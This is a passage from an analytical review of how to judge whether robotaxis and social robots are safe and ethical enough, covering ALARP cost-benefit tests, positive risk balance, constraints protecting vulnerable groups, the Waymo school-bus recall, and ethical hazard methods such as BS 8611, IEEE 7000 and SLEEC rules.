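| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually press for more |

The top band rests on the idea that everybody has an unconditional right to some level of protection. In the lower two bands, costs and benefits matter most. The legal duty to do everything reasonably practicable applies in all three bands, so an employer can meet it and still be left with an unacceptable risk, as the nuclear regulator, ONR, explains to its inspectors in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025).

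HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", and they would barely constrain robotaxis. In a city of a million people, a fleet could kill 99 residents a year, which no city would accept, and still keep the average resident's annual risk of death below 1 in 10,000. HSE expects public concern about the hazard to matter far more than the numerical limit in such cases. That is realistic, but it gives engineers no target to design to.

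The decision therefore depends mostly on the gross-disproportion test. The employer divides the cost of a safety measure by the value of the harm it would prevent, and may reject the measure only if the result exceeds a "disproportion factor". HSE has no formula for this factor, but it has rules of thumb that date from a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

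HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating this risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth only £9,283 in avoided casualties, because the explosion is so unlikely. With a factor of 10 applied to this value, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

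Suppose a robotaxi operator could fit an extra night-vision sensor to its whole fleet for £4 million, and the sensor would avert deaths and injuries valued at £1 million. The ratio of cost to benefit is 4. With the same sensor, cars and accident forecasts, the operator may leave the sensor out if the factor is 3 but must fit it if the factor is 10.

HSE might press the operator to fit the sensor even at a factor of 3. The checklist warns that the inputs to the calculation can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, so a cost only slightly over the threshold is not a compelling reason to reject a measure. If the sensor averted £3 million of harm, the ratio would be 1.3 and the operator would have to fit it under any of the usual factors.

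Much of the ethical judgement lies in choosing the factor. For the public, it is 10 when the risk is high and 2 when the risk is low, so the analyst has to decide whose risk to assess. The danger from a few hundred robotaxis is tiny when averaged over a city, but higher for a child who crosses a busy robotaxi route twice a day. HSE has employers assess risk for a hypothetical person, who may be the person most exposed. An analyst who uses the average resident instead has nearly ensured a low factor. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for major chemical sites, allowed assessors to raise the factor where many children or elderly people lived nearby.

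The £1 million also depends on a moral judgement, because it includes a price for a death. HSE's checklist sets that price at £1,336,800 in 2003 money, so at that price the sensor saves about three-quarters of a life. The £4 million is less open to dispute, because the operator may count only its own costs and cannot argue that it is unable to afford the sensor.

HSE also tells employers to check whether a measure that costs too much everywhere would be practicable in particular places. Suppose a quarter of the cars work the streets where most people walk after dark. If fitting those cars costs £1 million and averts £600,000 of the harm, the ratio of cost to benefit falls to 1.7, and the operator has to fit them even at a factor of 2. An operator that presented only the fleet-wide calculation would leave out the best option.

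Koopman and Widen think ALARP may be too strict for new technology, too lax, or both. It is strict because it demands further reduction even after a risk has become reasonable. It can be lax because, if there is no practicable way to make an immature machine safe enough, its developer could still claim to have done all it reasonably could. The unacceptable band should exclude such machines, but a limit that permits 99 deaths a year in one city will exclude few of them.

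### Safer than a human driver

Positive risk balance is the requirement that an automated vehicle cause less harm overall than human driving. Germany's ethics commission made it a condition for licensing, and according to Koopman and Widen, the German car industry has followed it since. The requirement is intuitive and does not demand perfection. Koopman and Widen also cite survey research by Liu and colleagues in which respondents found a vehicle four or five times as safe as a human driver only tolerable. To be broadly acceptable, it had to be a hundred times as safe.

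The balance is hard to measure, first because human drivers' risk varies with the road, the conditions and the driver. In Pennsylvania, deaths per mile are about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A robotaxi that drives on city streets in fair weather will look good beside a national average that includes snow, rural roads at dusk and drunk drivers. Analysts have to weight the human data to match where, when and among whom the robotaxi drives. Whether to include drunk drivers is a policy choice, and Britain's draft principles exclude them.

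Differences in equipment also distort the comparison. Suppose the death rate of the ordinary fleet, much of it old and without automatic emergency braking, is indexed at 100, and a new car with emergency braking has a rate of 80 with a person driving and 90 with the computer driving. The developer can truthfully advertise a 10% improvement on the average car, although the death rate is 12.5% higher than with a person driving the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*, because the benefit of the brakes offsets the computer's worse driving. Something similar may already have happened with driver-assistance features. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall, which estimated that early adopters of one such feature crashed 11% more often with it on than off, though cars using it still compared well with the national fleet.

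Then there is the rarity of deaths. Koopman and Widen put the American rate at about one per 74 million miles. Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without killing anyone, and its true rate is *p* deaths per mile. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for very small *p* is almost exactly e^(−*np*). To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, an analyst needs a record so clean that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would achieve it only 5% of the time:

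e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = 2.996, or roughly 3, and *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With *p* at 1 in 74 million, the fleet must drive about 222 million miles without a death. British roads are safer, at one death per 192 million miles, so the same proof there requires 576 million miles.

Good fleets will often fail this test. A fleet that is twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance (e^(−1.5)) of covering 222 million miles without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 351 million miles. The calculation assumes that the driving software stays the same, but developers keep changing it. It also treats deaths as independent, but a bad update or a city-wide power cut could cause several crashes at once.

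### What the robotaxi record supports

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them arrives sooner, and it is encouraging. In late 2025, Waymo claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, a reduction of about 92%. The reduction could still be large even with a fair amount of error in the human baseline. If the matched baseline were only half as dangerous as the one Waymo used, the reduction would be 83%.

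The evidence on deaths is weaker. In the 2026 essay *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman credits the industry with progress towards fair comparisons but maintains that no company yet has enough data for a credible conclusion about death rates. At Waymo's October 2025 pace of about two million miles a week, driving 222 million miles would take just over two years, a period that would span many software releases.

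Predicting deaths from injuries requires assuming that the two fall together, which they may not. A robotaxi could eliminate the low-speed collisions that make up most injury crashes but still have a rare, severe failure that few human drivers have.

A company's safety record also depends on which crashes it counts. Robotaxi developers often point out that the other driver was at fault. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that is hit from behind twice as often as human drivers are, perhaps because it brakes without visible cause. The driver behind would usually be legally at fault, so most of the extra crashes would not appear in the fleet's at-fault record. Koopman and Widen want companies to do better than human drivers on both at-fault crashes and total crashes, which seems right, since people are harmed whoever is at fault.

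### Why Koopman and Widen reject a single total

Koopman and Widen accept that a positive risk balance is necessary but deny that it is sufficient. Most of their reasons concern who gets hurt and how.

One concern is *risk transfer*, an increase in one group's risk that accompanies a fall in another's or in the total. In his 2026 essay, Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill their affluent passengers but triple the risk to pedestrians. America had 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022. Tripling that would give about 22,600, compared with the roughly 40,000 people who now die on its roads each year. Total deaths would fall by more than 40%, but more people who could not afford a robotaxi would be killed.

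In *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, Menon and Alexander (2018) argue that developers must explicitly justify transferring risk from some people to others, even when overall risk falls. They do not treat every such transfer as wrong. Many societies accept compulsory vaccination, for example, which reduces deaths overall but harms a few vulnerable people. They also found that safety guidance outside the nuclear industry offered little help in balancing one risk against another.

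HSE does have a rule for safety measures that move risk from one person to another, but it fits robotaxis badly because the result depends on how the analyst describes the hazard. If the hazard is the same, as when a fan blows fumes out of a factory and into the street, the employer subtracts the new harm from the benefit. If the hazard is different, the employer must reduce the new risk separately. For example, scaffolders who put up a screen to protect passers-by from falling tools may themselves fall, so their employer must make that work safe as well. If a robotaxi's hazard is described as "collision", the passengers' gains can offset the pedestrians' losses, but if it is described as "striking a pedestrian", the developer must deal with the pedestrians' risk separately.

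Lawbreaking and negligence are another reason for limits that apply whatever the total risk. If a driver runs a red light and kills someone, a court does not acquit them for having saved lives elsewhere. Koopman and Widen want to hold computer drivers to the same standard. They argue that negligent driving should be extremely rare, and that a developer who finds a traffic law too restrictive should lobby to change it. Similarly, American regulators already order or negotiate recalls over particular dangerous behaviours, and historically they have not weighed a vehicle's overall record against those behaviours.

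They also worry about inequity before any product goes on sale. Developers test immature cars on public roads, and residents of a poor district who are hurt may receive less compensation than residents of a rich one. In San Francisco, 11 of the fire department's 74 reports of robotaxi interference came from around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district, and a citywide average would hide this concentration. It does not prove unfair exposure, because the Tenderloin also has some of the country's busiest emergency services, so robotaxis would meet more fire engines there anyway.

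To make room for such concerns, Koopman and Widen propose redefining several core safety terms. *Risk* combines the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, with how much the consequences matter to stakeholders. A series of minor injuries that all happen to wheelchair users can then count for more than the same injuries considered separately. A *safety constraint* is a limit that stakeholders' requirements impose on risk or on some other aspect of the system. A system is *acceptable* if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints.

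Under these definitions, a developer cannot make up for breaching one constraint by reducing risk elsewhere. Positive risk balance remains as one constraint among several. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, adopt this view and argue that it holds for any complex system, autonomous or not. For a self-navigating ferry, they wrote each constraint as a contract in which a component guarantees something, such as a safe distance from obstacles, provided that stated assumptions hold. A practical advantage is that the contracts show which supplier must meet each guarantee.

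### Minimising the total within limits

Koopman and Widen describe safety as constrained optimisation in several dimensions but do not write out the problem. A simple version is

minimise R(x) = r₁(x) + r₂(x) + … + rₙ(x)

subject to rᵢ(x) ≤ Lᵢ for every group i,

and bₖ(x) ≤ εₖ for every forbidden behaviour k.

Here x is the whole design, including the software, the speeds and the districts served. The expected yearly deaths in group i are rᵢ, and Lᵢ is the most allowed for that group. The rate of a forbidden behaviour, such as running red lights, is bₖ. Its ceiling εₖ is slightly above zero because no sensor is perfect. Positive risk balance can be included as the constraint R(x) ≤ R(human).

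Koopman borrows the economist Herbert Simon's idea of *satisficing*, in which a decision-maker accepts any option that meets every threshold and treats further improvement as optional. He therefore would not insist on minimising risk. This keeps people from demanding perfection, but it also lets a developer stop reducing risk once the fleet is just within its limits. Adding ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) would help because it obliges the developer to keep lowering the total risk until the effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

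Koopman and Widen quote a test case from the transport researcher Noah Goodall, in which an automated fleet kills 1,000 fewer car occupants than human drivers do but 100 more pedestrians, so 900 fewer people die. The fleet passes if only the total counts, but if the limit L for pedestrians is the number who die under human driving, the fleet exceeds it by 100.

Giving pedestrian deaths a heavier weight cannot replace a limit, because a large enough benefit to passengers will outweigh those deaths at any weight. The limit exists to prevent this. If each pedestrian death counts as five, the fleet still comes out 500 ahead. At a weight of 11 the fleet fails, but it would pass again if it saved 1,200 occupants.

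Enforcing the limit can reduce passengers' gain, and its supporters should say so. For example, if engineers brought pedestrian deaths back to the old level by making the cars slower near crossings, more people might keep driving themselves. The figures in the last row are invented.

| Option | Change in occupant deaths | Change in pedestrian deaths | Change in total | Within the pedestrian limit? |
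|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Goodall's fleet | −1,000 | +100 | −900 | No |
| Slower fleet | −700 | 0 | −700 | Yes |

Choosing the slower fleet results in 200 more deaths than choosing Goodall's. Whether that choice is right depends partly on who the pedestrians are. If everyone walks and rides about equally, Goodall's fleet lowers each person's overall chance of being killed, and a well-informed pedestrian might well vote for it. The case for the limit is much stronger when the extra victims are people who seldom ride, such as children walking to school.

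The answer in Goodall's case also depends on how strict the limit is. Adding 100 pedestrian deaths to 7,522 a year is an increase of 1.3%. The European expert group's recommendation would rule that out, while Britain's draft might allow it. Koopman's position has shifted a little. In 2024 he and Widen wanted no net transfer of risk onto vulnerable groups, while his 2026 essay rules out a "substantive" increase for any identifiable group. He does not put a number on "substantive", so the essay does not settle Goodall's case.

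### The school buses

Waymo's handling of stopped school buses is the clearest real example of a company breaking a legal duty despite a good crash record. The first federal investigation followed video of a Waymo car in Atlanta going around a stopped bus that had its stop arm out. The 2025 recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, 2026). The regulator's new inquiry, a "recall query" opened on 6 November 2026, covers 2,895. That is almost three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six.

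Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after the November 2025 update, but that the public cannot see the total. A recall query is not a finding, and without the total and the number of stopped buses the cars met before and after the update, outsiders cannot tell whether the rate fell. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. That claim and the regulator's count could both be true if the later incidents clustered in the winter. A lack of citations is fairly weak evidence, though, because police can cite only what somebody sees or records.

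None of this shows up in the crash totals, and Waymo could break this law for years while keeping an excellent injury record. Under the invented figures used earlier for a wrongly passed bus, a child is in the road one time in 50, and when one is, the car fails to avoid the child one time in 10,000. The 25 violations that the schools recorded would together have carried a 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting a child.

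An analyst who looked only at positive risk balance would therefore find no problem. ALARP would not excuse the violations either, although it weighs costs, because HSE does not accept cost-benefit analysis as an argument against a statutory duty. Koopman and Widen's definition applies most directly. Under it, passing a stopped school bus is a forbidden behaviour, and the fleet is unacceptable if the rate exceeds its ceiling, even if the fleet has made pedestrians safer elsewhere.

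Setting that ceiling at zero would demand more than human drivers achieve, since they pass school buses too. Five other vehicles passed the bus in the Austin incident that federal investigators examined. A useful distinction is between a car that fails to detect the stop arm and one that detects it and proceeds anyway. Engineers can reduce detection failures but never quite eliminate them, whereas a developer can prohibit planned violations outright. The prediction error behind the recall lay between the two. Such a fault is also more like a policy than one driver's lapse, because every car runs the same software.

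### Delay costs lives

The most serious objection to all these limits is that people die while developers try to meet them. Koopman and Widen attribute the popular version of this objection to *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND, an American research institute. The argument is that if automated cars are even 10% safer than human drivers, replacing every human driver would save about 4,000 American lives a year, and holding the cars back until they meet further conditions would lose those lives.

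The figure of 4,000 lives assumes immediate national adoption. A fleet driving two million miles a week covers 104 million miles a year, over which human drivers would kill one or two people. If the fleet were 10% safer than human drivers, it would save about one life every seven years. Delaying today's robotaxis would therefore directly cause few extra deaths. But if a year's delay now also delayed national adoption by a year, the 4,000 lives would count as an indirect effect of the delay. It is uncertain whether national adoption would be delayed, because developers learn from road experience but can also lose years to a scandal.

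Koopman and Widen add that nobody can know at the start whether the cars are 10% safer, as the rule of three shows. An early launch may expose today's road users to extra danger for the benefit of later ones, based on a forecast by the company that profits from the launch. Menon and Alexander would allow a developer to accept higher risk in the short term if it can demonstrate that fewer people will die in the long term. They require the developer to justify this explicitly in the safety case, and would use the argument only to adjust other ways of balancing risks.

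The objection is strong against a limit that would keep a whole fleet off the road for a marginal gain, as a strict reading of Goodall's case might. It is very weak against the school-bus rule, because an operator can keep its cars away from school routes at the beginning and end of the school day and carry on everywhere else, with almost no additional deaths.

### Groups without end

A more technical objection is that some group will always do worse if an analyst divides people into small enough groups, because any new kind of driver will have some new kinds of crash. For example, left-handed cyclists over 60 may do worse under automation even if cyclists, left-handed people and the over-60s all do better.

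Some groups can appear worse off by chance alone. Suppose automation doesn't change the risk to any of 100 groups, and an analyst tests each group for harm at the usual 5% significance level. About five will appear worse off on average, and if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one will is over 99%. A rule against any measured increase in risk to any group would therefore ban almost every vehicle, including those that put no group at greater risk.

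The best reply is to name the groups in advance and give a reason for each. Koopman and Widen's candidates include children, the elderly, road workers, pedestrians, cyclists, people with impaired mobility or senses, and people with darker skin. These are people whom drivers already endanger more, whom cameras may detect less well, or whom society has treated badly. None of these reasons would justify singling out an arbitrary group such as left-handed cyclists over 60. If an unpredicted pattern turns up later, engineers should look for its cause. A software fault that explains the pattern is a reason to act. If they find no cause and the pattern doesn't recur in new data, it may well be noise.

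The statistical problem remains. Pedestrians account for just under a fifth of American road deaths, or roughly one pedestrian death per 390 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 1.2 billion miles without killing a pedestrian to show that it meets the pedestrian limit. The distance would be far longer for road workers. Nobody can verify these limits from deaths before launch, so assessors have to rely on injuries, near misses and tests of how well the car detects each group, which makes the limits less firm in practice than they look when written as an inequality.

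### Limits that conflict

The constraints may also be impossible to meet together. Suppose a robotaxi has stopped behind a school bus with its stop arm out, and an ambulance comes up behind the robotaxi. The robotaxi may not pass the bus or obstruct the ambulance. If there is nowhere to pull over, no action satisfies both rules, so there is no permitted x in the notation above.

Developers can often remove the conflict by changing the design and not just the manoeuvre. They can have the car leave more room when stopping, take another street or drive more slowly, or they can withdraw it from a district. Where a conflict remains, somebody has to rank the rules, as Waymo did for school buses. The ranking determines what the car does, but the car still breaks the lower-ranked rule, and the developer should record and count these violations.

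For the fleet as a whole, if each group's limit is its risk under human driving, not deploying the cars always satisfies the limits. They can therefore rule out a particular fleet, but they always leave society a permissible option. Most of Koopman's constraints have this property because he frames them as comparisons with human drivers. Absolute limits don't guarantee a permissible option. About 1 in 8,500 Americans dies on the roads each year, so human driving would also fail HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 if it applied to road travel as a whole. Human driving would likewise fail a ban on ever breaking a traffic law.

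If the cars would have saved hundreds of lives, refusing to deploy them means those lives are lost, and at some point people will want to relax a limit instead. Koopman and Widen let stakeholders set the constraints, but they do not explain who counts as a stakeholder or who decides when stakeholders disagree. Passengers, cyclists, fire departments and shareholders would each choose a different limit to relax. HSE expects such boundaries to emerge from long deliberation and negotiation, with a public regulator in charge. Without a similar process for robotaxis, the developer will probably make the choice.

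## Identifying ethical hazards during design

Designers can set limits only on harms they have thought of. Conventional hazard analysis is good at finding ways a machine could crush, burn or trip someone, but it is much less likely to identify ethical hazards, such as a child believing that her toy loves her. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) points out that ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, lists hazards from battery charging, robot motion and wrong autonomous decisions, but includes no ethical hazards and excludes toys. To find such hazards before writing rules about them, designers can use BS 8611, IEEE 7000 or Hansson's ethical risk analysis.

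### Ethical hazards under BS 8611

BS 8611 is British guidance on the ethical design of robots. In March 2023, the national standards body, BSI, replaced the first edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), with *BS 8611:2023* (2023). The revision updated a table and two clauses to help users identify ethical risks.

The standard's vocabulary comes from safety engineering. An ethical harm is "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being". An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given the frequency and severity of people's exposure to the hazard. The first edition listed 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes deception, addiction, loss of privacy and loss of employment. For each hazard, the standard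 suggests how to reduce the risk and how to check that the measure works.

*Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) applies the first edition to RoboTed, a teddy bear invented for the purpose. RoboTed recognises its owner's face, tells stories, chats through a cloud service, crawls, and has a childminder mode that lets parents watch, listen and speak through it. The paper identifies 13 hazards, rates each one low, medium or high, and proposes a mitigation for each. The table lists five of the hazards, with a possible check added in the last column.

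| Class | Hazard | Level | Mitigation | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Someone trips over the crawling bear | Medium | Make crawling audible | Test whether adults hear it in a noisy room |
| Psychological | The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Avoid language that suggests feelings | Interview children after some weeks of play |
| Psychological | Parents rely on the childminder mode | High | Remove the mode | Confirm that nobody can watch or listen through the bear |
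| Privacy and security | Investigators cannot reconstruct an accident | High | Log the last few hours inside the bear | Stage an accident and reconstruct it from the log |
| Environmental | Owners cannot repair faults | Medium | Use replaceable parts and publish a manual | Ask a local workshop to replace the battery |

Removing the childminder mode is the most drastic of these measures. The team judged the consequences of over-reliance so serious that they rejected the function instead of trying to make it safer. In effect, they set a limit that applies regardless of the benefits.

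Deception is harder to deal with. Winfield and colleagues would stop the chatbot from saying things like "I like you" or "Why are you sad?" A tester could check for such statements by running thousands of conversations and searching the transcripts, but could not learn from them what children believe. To find that out, researchers would have to ask children who had lived with the bear whether they think it misses them when they are at school.

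The bear could easily pass the transcript test but fail the interviews. Winfield and colleagues also assessed Purrble, a real plush toy that helps children manage their emotions and cannot speak. Its vibrating "heartbeat" slows when a child strokes it. People attribute life and emotions to the toy even though its software is little more than a counter, which might add one point for a touch on the back and subtract 20 when someone turns it upside down.

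The team found 12 hazards in Purrble but did not list deception, even though the toy is presented to children as an anxious creature that needs soothing. This illusion is part of how Purrble is meant to work, so removing it might also remove the benefit. The team did identify dependency as a hazard, because a child who relies on Purrble may become more anxious when the battery dies or a sibling has taken it. They suggested a low-battery indicator and limits on playing time, but do not report that the manufacturer, Sproutel, adopted either.

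### From values to requirements in IEEE 7000

BS 8611 concentrates on harms, while IEEE 7000 also covers the good a product might do. The engineering association IEEE (2021) published it in September 2021, and ISO (2022) adopted it as an international standard the following year. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) is the fullest short account of the standard. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, so the paper's praise for it deserves some caution.

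A team begins with a concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system and in what setting. It then asks a broad group of stakeholders three questions, each from a different moral theory:

- Utilitarianism: which values would gain or suffer if people used the system on a large scale?
- Virtue ethics: what would long-term use do to people's characters?
- Duty ethics: which personal principles does the system affect that team members consider important enough to preserve in society?

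The team sorts the answers into *core values*, such as privacy, and *value qualities*, the particular ways a core value matters in this product. It consults law and philosophy for qualities that the stakeholders missed. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. One criterion is that the organisation must not use people merely as a means to an end.

Next, the team turns each value quality into an *ethical value requirement*, preferably with a testable threshold. It then identifies threats that could prevent the product from meeting the requirement and designs a control against each one. A numbered Value Register links every control to the value behind it.

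Suppose RoboTed's designers had kept the childminder mode. The core value might be privacy, and the value quality might be that a child knows when her parents are listening. The requirement could be that 95 out of 100 five-year-olds can tell this within five seconds. One threat is that parents speak through the bear's synthetic voice, and the control is to transmit their own voices. If an engineer later proposed a single cheaper voice for everything, the register would show what the change would undo. Some requirements apply to the organisation rather than the product, such as a ban on advertising the bear as a babysitter. Requirements at this stage are still ordinary sentences. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) would then turn them into formal rules.

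The documented applications are mostly to software services. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, innovation-management students identified 54 ways the platform could violate a value and 63 values it could promote. But the company had already fixed its business purpose, and management was reluctant to change its mission. The chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform was more favourable, describing an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system", and would use the method again. That figure is one manager's impression, and Spiekermann and Winkler do not name a feature that either organisation added or dropped as a result.

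### Who bears the risk, who benefits and who decides

Even a complete list of hazards or values can fail to show that one person runs a risk for another's benefit. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson designed ethical risk analysis to expose such arrangements. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) describes the method in three steps. The analyst first identifies everyone concerned and classifies them as risk-exposed, beneficiaries or decision-makers, with some people having several roles. The analyst then looks for ethically problematic combinations of roles, and finally considers individual trade-offs, distribution, rights and power. Hansson intends this to supplement conventional risk analysis, which is still needed to estimate probabilities and severities.

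Hansson and Hermansson had earlier proposed seven questions about these roles. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* (Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, 2026) applies them to nuclear power, but the questions also fit RoboTed well. The answers below assume that the bear still has its childminder mode.

| Question | Answer for RoboTed |
|---|---|
| How far do those exposed to the risk benefit? | The owner gets play and stories. A visiting friend gets one afternoon of play, and the bear's camera records her too. |
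| Is the distribution fair? | Doubtful. The child bears most of the psychological risk, while her parents gain free time and the company gains sales. |
| Could redistribution or compensation make it fairer? | Partly. The company could process recordings inside the bear, but money would hardly compensate a child for misplaced attachment. |
| How far do those exposed decide? | Parents decide for the owner. Nobody asks the friend. |
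| Do they have the relevant information? | Parents can read a privacy notice. The child may not know when her parents are listening. |
| Can some of them not take part in the decision? | Young children cannot give informed consent, though designers can observe them in trials. |
| Does the decision-maker benefit from others' exposure? | Yes, both the company and the parents do. |

The BS 8611 assessment of RoboTed treats privacy as a matter of stolen data and recommends deleting recordings immediately after use. It leaves out the visiting friend, a child the bear records without parental consent even if nobody steals the data.

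The questions also cast doubt on parental consent as a safeguard. Parents normally protect a child's interests, but here they benefit from the childminder mode too. This strengthens the case for removing the mode instead of adding a consent screen.

Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand acknowledge that what counts as fair under Hansson's method depends on the moral theory the analyst chooses. They would judge fairness by people's basic capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. For RoboTed, that might mean asking whether the child still learns to make friends. An analyst who chose a different theory could reach a different verdict on the same table.

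### Scoring a loss of dignity

Risk combines likelihood and severity. Likelihood can sometimes be measured even for a harm like lost dignity. For example, a care home could count how often a robot enters a room while a resident is undressing. Severity is harder to measure, since one resident may hardly notice and another may feel humiliated for days. No figure for humiliation is comparable to the monetary value that Britain's safety regulator puts on a death. Winfield and colleagues note that no agreed measures exist even for over-trust or excessive dependence on a toy, and that the harm varies with culture and the individual.

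The most explicit attempt at numbers is *ff4ERA* (2025), a scoring method that its developers demonstrate on a care robot whose patient refuses medication. For each type of harm, it multiplies a risk level, an importance weight and a degree of certainty:

- physical harm: 78 × 0.573 × 0.632 = 28.25
- loss of trust: 65 × 0.145 × 0.525 = 4.95
- violation of autonomy: 25 × 0.282 × 0.648 = 4.57

Physical harm scores nearly six times as high as any other hazard under weights based on the judgements of a single assumed expert. With equal weights, physical harm would score 16.4 and loss of trust 11.4, a ratio of less than 1.5 to 1. The developers' own sensitivity analysis found that the expert-set weights and certainty values dominate the results.

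The certainty value also causes a logical problem. For physical harm, 0.632 is the certainty that the risk is *high*, but for autonomy, 0.648 is the certainty that the risk is *low*. So the autonomy score would rise if the expert became more certain that the robot was respecting the patient's autonomy.

The rules that produce the risk levels contain a more contentious moral judgement. Under one rule, the violation of autonomy is low if the patient has low competence or refuses unclearly. In the example, the robot's insistence is 7 out of 10, yet the risk to autonomy is only 25%. Under this rule, a person with dementia who mumbles "no" would have little autonomy for the robot to violate. One could just as well argue that such a patient needs the most protection from an insistent machine. Readers can't see this disagreement in the final score, but they can find it by reading the rules.

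Scores may still be useful for prompting discussion. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* defends numerical ratings in medical research on the grounds that they reveal where assessors disagree. If a nurse rates the autonomy risk at 80 and an engineer rates it at 25, the team should find out why before averaging the scores. For some harms, it may be better to set a limit instead of a score, such as allowing the robot to ask a patient to take a pill no more than twice before calling a carer.

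### How much depends on who takes part

Spiekermann and Winkler describe two groups of students who analysed a location-tracking system for older customers in a fashion shop. One group had read a list of ethical principles that included privacy, and it identified privacy as the most important issue. The other group had no list, but went to the shop and talked to customers. It concluded that helpfulness was the system's most important value, and that privacy mattered less to these customers if they got help in return. Spiekermann and Winkler take this as evidence that lists bias the search for ethical issues. But only the second group visited the shop, and the visit may have mattered more than the missing list.

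The visit alone could not settle the ranking, because older customers' willingness to trade their data does not remove anyone's legal rights. Under IEEE 7000, the organisation considers law and existing ethical guidelines when it ranks values, which could move privacy back up the list.

Lists have gaps as well. At least five of RoboTed's 13 hazards were missing from the first edition of BS 8611, including weak security and the lack of an accident log. Purrble's assessors credit colleagues with backgrounds in psychology, ethics and social robotics for finding indirect harms, such as friction between siblings. Two members of the team had also published the research behind the toy's design, so they knew it unusually well, but people who have worked on an idea may find it harder to see the idea itself as a hazard. That could be why deception is missing from their list, though the paper doesn't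 explain the omission.

Winfield and colleagues recommend involving potential users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds, with psychologists or social scientists to help interpret the users' answers. Lay people can contribute a good deal. Participants in the community discussions reported in *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) raised inappropriate attachment and misuse of personal data, as well as injury, as risks of wellbeing robots. They also asked for the robots to be tested on a diverse cross-section of people.

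### Do these methods find what hazard analysis misses?

The assessment of Purrble provides the most direct evidence. Sproutel already had certificates of compliance with product-safety requirements, but the assessors still found 12 hazards, seven of them psychological. The assessment was not a comparison of two methods, however, because the assessors deliberately left out hazards common to all toys, such as choking. Two of the 12 were physical hazards that a safety engineer could have found: the hard battery pack could hurt someone if a child threw the toy, and the unwashable fur could spread infection.

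*The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) reports a more formal comparison using a smart teddy bear, a bike-courier app and a telemedicine system. Participants produced more than three times as many ideas about values when they used the three moral theories as when they used product roadmapping, a business technique for planning future features. With the theories, they also anticipated harms to a broader range of people. But roadmapping is a weak comparator because companies use it to decide what to build and sell, not to find harms. A count of ideas also doesn't show how many harms were serious or likely.

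None of these studies compared a team using hazard analysis with a team using an ethical method on the same robot, and none followed a product after sale to see which predictions came true. A retrospective test would need fairly few resources. Germany banned the doll My Friend Cayla for privacy reasons, so researchers could give its original design to two teams who had never heard of it, one using each method, and see which found the privacy problem.

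## Writing social, legal and ethical norms as checkable rules

A norm written in everyday language, such as "the robot should respect the user's wishes", is hard to test, and two such norms can contradict each other without anybody noticing. SLEEC rules, which express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, address both problems. Each rule states what a robot must do when something happens, how soon, and with what exceptions, in a language precise enough for software to search for contradictions. The rules limit how the robot may carry out its task but do not set the task itself.

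The method for turning principles into rules comes from *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022). In 2026, Calinescu and colleagues, an overlapping group, made it part of a longer process that begins by listing the robot's capabilities and ends by checking its design.

### From a principle to a rule

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the process with a prototype home robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps the person cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency. They list what the robot can sense and do, because its capabilities create duties as well as help it fulfil them. For example, a camera that can recognise a fall also raises privacy questions, and a robot that can tell when somebody is unwell needs a way to get help.

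The team then chooses the principles that matter for this robot. Townsend and colleagues start from seven duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, including justice, benevolence and not doing harm, and add principles from law, professional codes and the user's culture. Ross did not rank his duties, so the team must decide which one takes priority in each situation. The list includes empathy because designers need it to understand how a user is doing, though nobody expects the robot to feel it.

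A robot cannot detect autonomy, so the team needs a proxy that it can detect. For emergency calls, the proxy is assent. The robot asks whether it may call for help, and its speech recognition returns a yes or a no. In the rule language, a reading like this is a *measure*, and something that happens at a particular moment, such as a smoke alarm or a phone call, is an *event*.

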